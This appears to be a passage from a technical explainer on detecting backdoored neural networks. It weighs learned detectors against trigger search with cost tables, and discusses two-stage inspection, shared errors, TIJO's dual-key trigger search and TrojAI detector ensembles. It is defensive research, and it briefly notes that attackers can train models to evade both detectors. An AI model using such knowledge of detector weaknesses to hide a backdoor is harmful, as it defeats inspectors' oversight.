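| Kind of model | *F* | *M* | *V* | 80*V* + 396*F* | 15*M* | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily replaced | 1 | 100 | 0 | 396 | 1,500 | Learned detector |
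| Costly to replace | 50 | 100 | 20 | 21,400 | 1,500 | Trigger search |
| Safety-critical | 50 | 10,000 | 20 | 21,400 | 150,000 | Learned detector |

A customer who can easily download another model loses little by rejecting a clean one and has no use for a trigger. If the model is hard to replace, the classifier's 396 extra false rejections are reason enough to prefer the trigger search. The customer can also use the trigger to help repair the model.

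For a safety-critical model, such as one that controls a vehicle, the cost of the 15 extra misses outweighs everything else. A reconstructed trigger would have to be worth about $1.6 million, or 16% of the cost of a miss, to change the result. It could conceivably be worth that much if it led investigators to the same backdoor in other vehicles.

The result also depends on how common backdoors are. If half of the 10,000 models had backdoors, the search would miss 750 more backdoored models than the learned detector and wrongly flag only 200 fewer clean ones. With *V* at zero, the search would be better only if a miss did less than 27% as much harm as a false rejection. Benchmarks in which half the models have backdoors therefore understate the importance of false alarms in a mostly clean repository.

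Two of the costs in the formula can be lower. *F* is much lower if the customer repairs flagged models instead of rejecting them, because repairing a clean model by mistake may reduce its accuracy only slightly. 80*V* is too high if the search flags some models without finding a working trigger, as PICCOLO does.

### Searching only the flagged models

An inspector can use the learned detector first and run the trigger search only on the models it flags. Reese and colleagues, from Perspecta and Indiana University Bloomington, suggest doing this with a detector that analyzes model weights. They offer the idea as future work and give no test results.

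In the example, the learned detector flags 590 models. If the two methods make independent errors, the search also flags 80% of the 95 backdoored models, or 76, and 1% of the 495 clean ones, or about 5. About 94% of the models flagged by both methods have a backdoor. Requiring both flags misses 24 backdoored models, compared with 20 for the search alone.

Running 590 searches instead of 10,000 cuts the computing time from about 35 days to two, if each search takes 300 seconds, roughly what ODSCAN takes on an object detector. The learned screen adds little to this once it has been trained, though making its reference models may take much longer.

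The next table gives the total cost for each kind of model, in thousands of dollars and excluding computing time, if the inspector accepts every model that the search does not confirm.

| Kind of model | Learned detector alone | Search alone | Search on flagged models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily replaced | 995 | 2,099 | 2,405 |
| Costly to replace | 25,250 | 5,350 | 1,130 |
| Safety-critical | 74,750 | 203,350 | 238,730 |

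Two-stage inspection is by far the cheapest option for models that are costly to replace, and the most expensive for the other two kinds. For safety-critical models, the inspector could instead run both methods on all 10,000 models and reject any that either method flags. If the two methods' errors are independent, this would miss one backdoored model and reject 589 clean ones. It would cost about 37,850, half as much as using the learned detector alone.

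### If both methods make the same mistakes

The two methods may not make independent errors. A weak backdoor may leave little trace in the weights and also be hard for a search to find. An attacker can also train a model to evade both methods. If a clean model has natural triggers, a search can find them, and whatever made the model vulnerable to them may also have made its weights look unusual.

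The overlap between the two methods' errors matters much more for false alarms than for misses. The learned detector misses five backdoored models and the search misses 20, so the two-stage inspection must miss between 20 and 25. But the number of clean models that both methods flag could be anywhere from zero to 99. At 99, the two-stage inspection would clear none of the clean models that the search would have flagged on its own, and fewer than half of the models flagged by both methods would have a backdoor.

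TrojAI's results suggest that detectors share errors, since many of the teams' best ones wrongly flagged the same clean models. The comparison did not separate learned detectors from trigger searches, so it doesn't show how often those two kinds make the same mistakes. An inspector with some models known to be clean can measure this by checking how many of the ones wrongly flagged by the learned detector are also flagged by the trigger search.

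### Flagged but unconfirmed models

If the search and the learned detector make independent errors, the search fails to confirm 509 of the 590 flagged models. Of those 509, 19 (3.7%) have a backdoor. This rate is low, but it is about 70 times the rate among the models the detector did not flag, where five of 9,410 have one. A flagged model should therefore still be treated as more suspect than an unflagged one, even after the search fails.

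Accepting all 509 models would cost 19*M* and rejecting them would cost 490*F*, so rejection is better when a miss costs more than about 26 times as much as a false rejection. This is true of the easily replaced and safety-critical models in the example. The inspector would then reject the same 590 models as with the learned detector alone, but would have triggers for 76 of the backdoored ones.

If a model is expensive to replace, the inspector can try a different search, since the first may have looked only for patches when the trigger was a photo filter. If the second search also caught 80% of backdoors, independently of the first, it would confirm 15 of the 19. The customer could also apply a repair that doesn't require knowing the trigger, or put the model behind an input filter and use it only for tasks where a wrong answer does little harm.

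### Classifiers that judge recovered triggers

Another way to combine the two approaches is to run the search on every model and train a classifier on what it finds. TopoTrigger, the SRI team's search for patches in image classifiers, does this. It penalizes patterns with more separate pieces, to keep the patches compact, and patterns that resemble earlier ones, to keep them varied. Reese and colleagues report that both penalties improved detection.

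*TIJO* (Sur, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) uses a much simpler classifier for models that answer questions about pictures. It addresses a "dual-key" backdoor, which works only if the picture contains a certain patch and the question contains a certain word. Searching for either part alone fails, because neither does anything without the other.

TIJO searches for the visual and text parts of the trigger at the same time. This is difficult because the model never receives the picture's pixels. A separate object detector picks out 36 boxes and describes each with a list of numbers, and it may miss a patch that the search is still adjusting. TIJO therefore adds the same adjustable list of numbers to every box's description while it tries different words in the question. It repeats this for every possible answer and records the lowest loss, which is close to zero if some combination of numbers and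 words reliably produces one of the answers. TIJO can convert the numbers into a patch afterwards if a person needs to see the visual part of the trigger.

| Method | AUC on dual-key backdoors |
|---|---|
| Weight analysis | 0.60 |
| TIJO, question only | 0.46 |
| TIJO, picture only | 0.67 |
| TIJO, both, changing one box | 0.72 |
| TIJO, both, changing all boxes | 0.92 |

A logistic regression turns the lowest loss into a probability. That loss is its only input, so it keeps the search's ranking of the models, and the AUC of 0.92 comes from the search. The labelled models serve mainly to set the threshold. TopoTrigger relies far more on its classifier than this method does.

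When Sur and colleagues used the recovered trigger's success rate instead of the loss, the AUC fell to 0.53, because the search could also find combinations that changed a clean model's answers. Some clean models also had a loss near zero, which the researchers attribute to natural triggers. A classifier given only the loss cannot correct the resulting errors.

### Combining the scores of several detectors

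An inspector with several detectors can also combine their scores. The idea goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority of fairly competent jurors is more reliable than any one of them if they judge independently. If three detectors are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they always make the same errors.

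TrojAI's testers combined detectors from each of the first nine rounds, using between five and 20 of the best from each. One combination, LASSO, was a weighted sum that could drop detectors by giving them zero weight. The other used a support vector machine, a more flexible method that kept them all. In every round, at least one combination beat the best single detector on the test models. The table gives their cross-entropy on the holdout models; lower is better.

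| Round | Best single detector | LASSO | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, images | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 2, images | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| 3, images | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 4, images | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 5, sentiment | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 6, sentiment | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 7, names in text | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 8, question answering | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| 9, three language tasks | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

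LASSO beat the best single detector in five rounds, and the support vector machine did so in four. In round 2, LASSO's cross-entropy of 0.72 was worse than if it had given every model a 0.5 probability of being backdoored. Between the test and holdout models, cross-entropy changed by an average of 14% for the best single detectors, 51% for LASSO and 60% for the support vector machine. Reese and colleagues blame overfitting and conclude that the best single detector is currently the more reliable choice.

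This table slightly favors the single detectors because the best one was picked after the holdout results were known, whereas an inspector would have to choose one in advance.

Reese and colleagues also suspect that the detectors were too similar. The average correlation between two detectors' scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the round and the set of models. Accurate detectors agree simply by being right, so these correlations alone don't prove that the detectors shared errors. If half the models have backdoors, two detectors that are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors have a correlation of 0.64. But many of the detectors were successive versions of the same program, and some pairs had a correlation of almost exactly 1, so the second detector added almost nothing.

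A separate TrojAI analysis found that combinations of detectors from different teams did better than combinations from a single team. This supports pairing methods that work in different ways, such as weight analysis and trigger search. The combined score is no easier to explain than any other score, but the inspector still has any trigger the search found.
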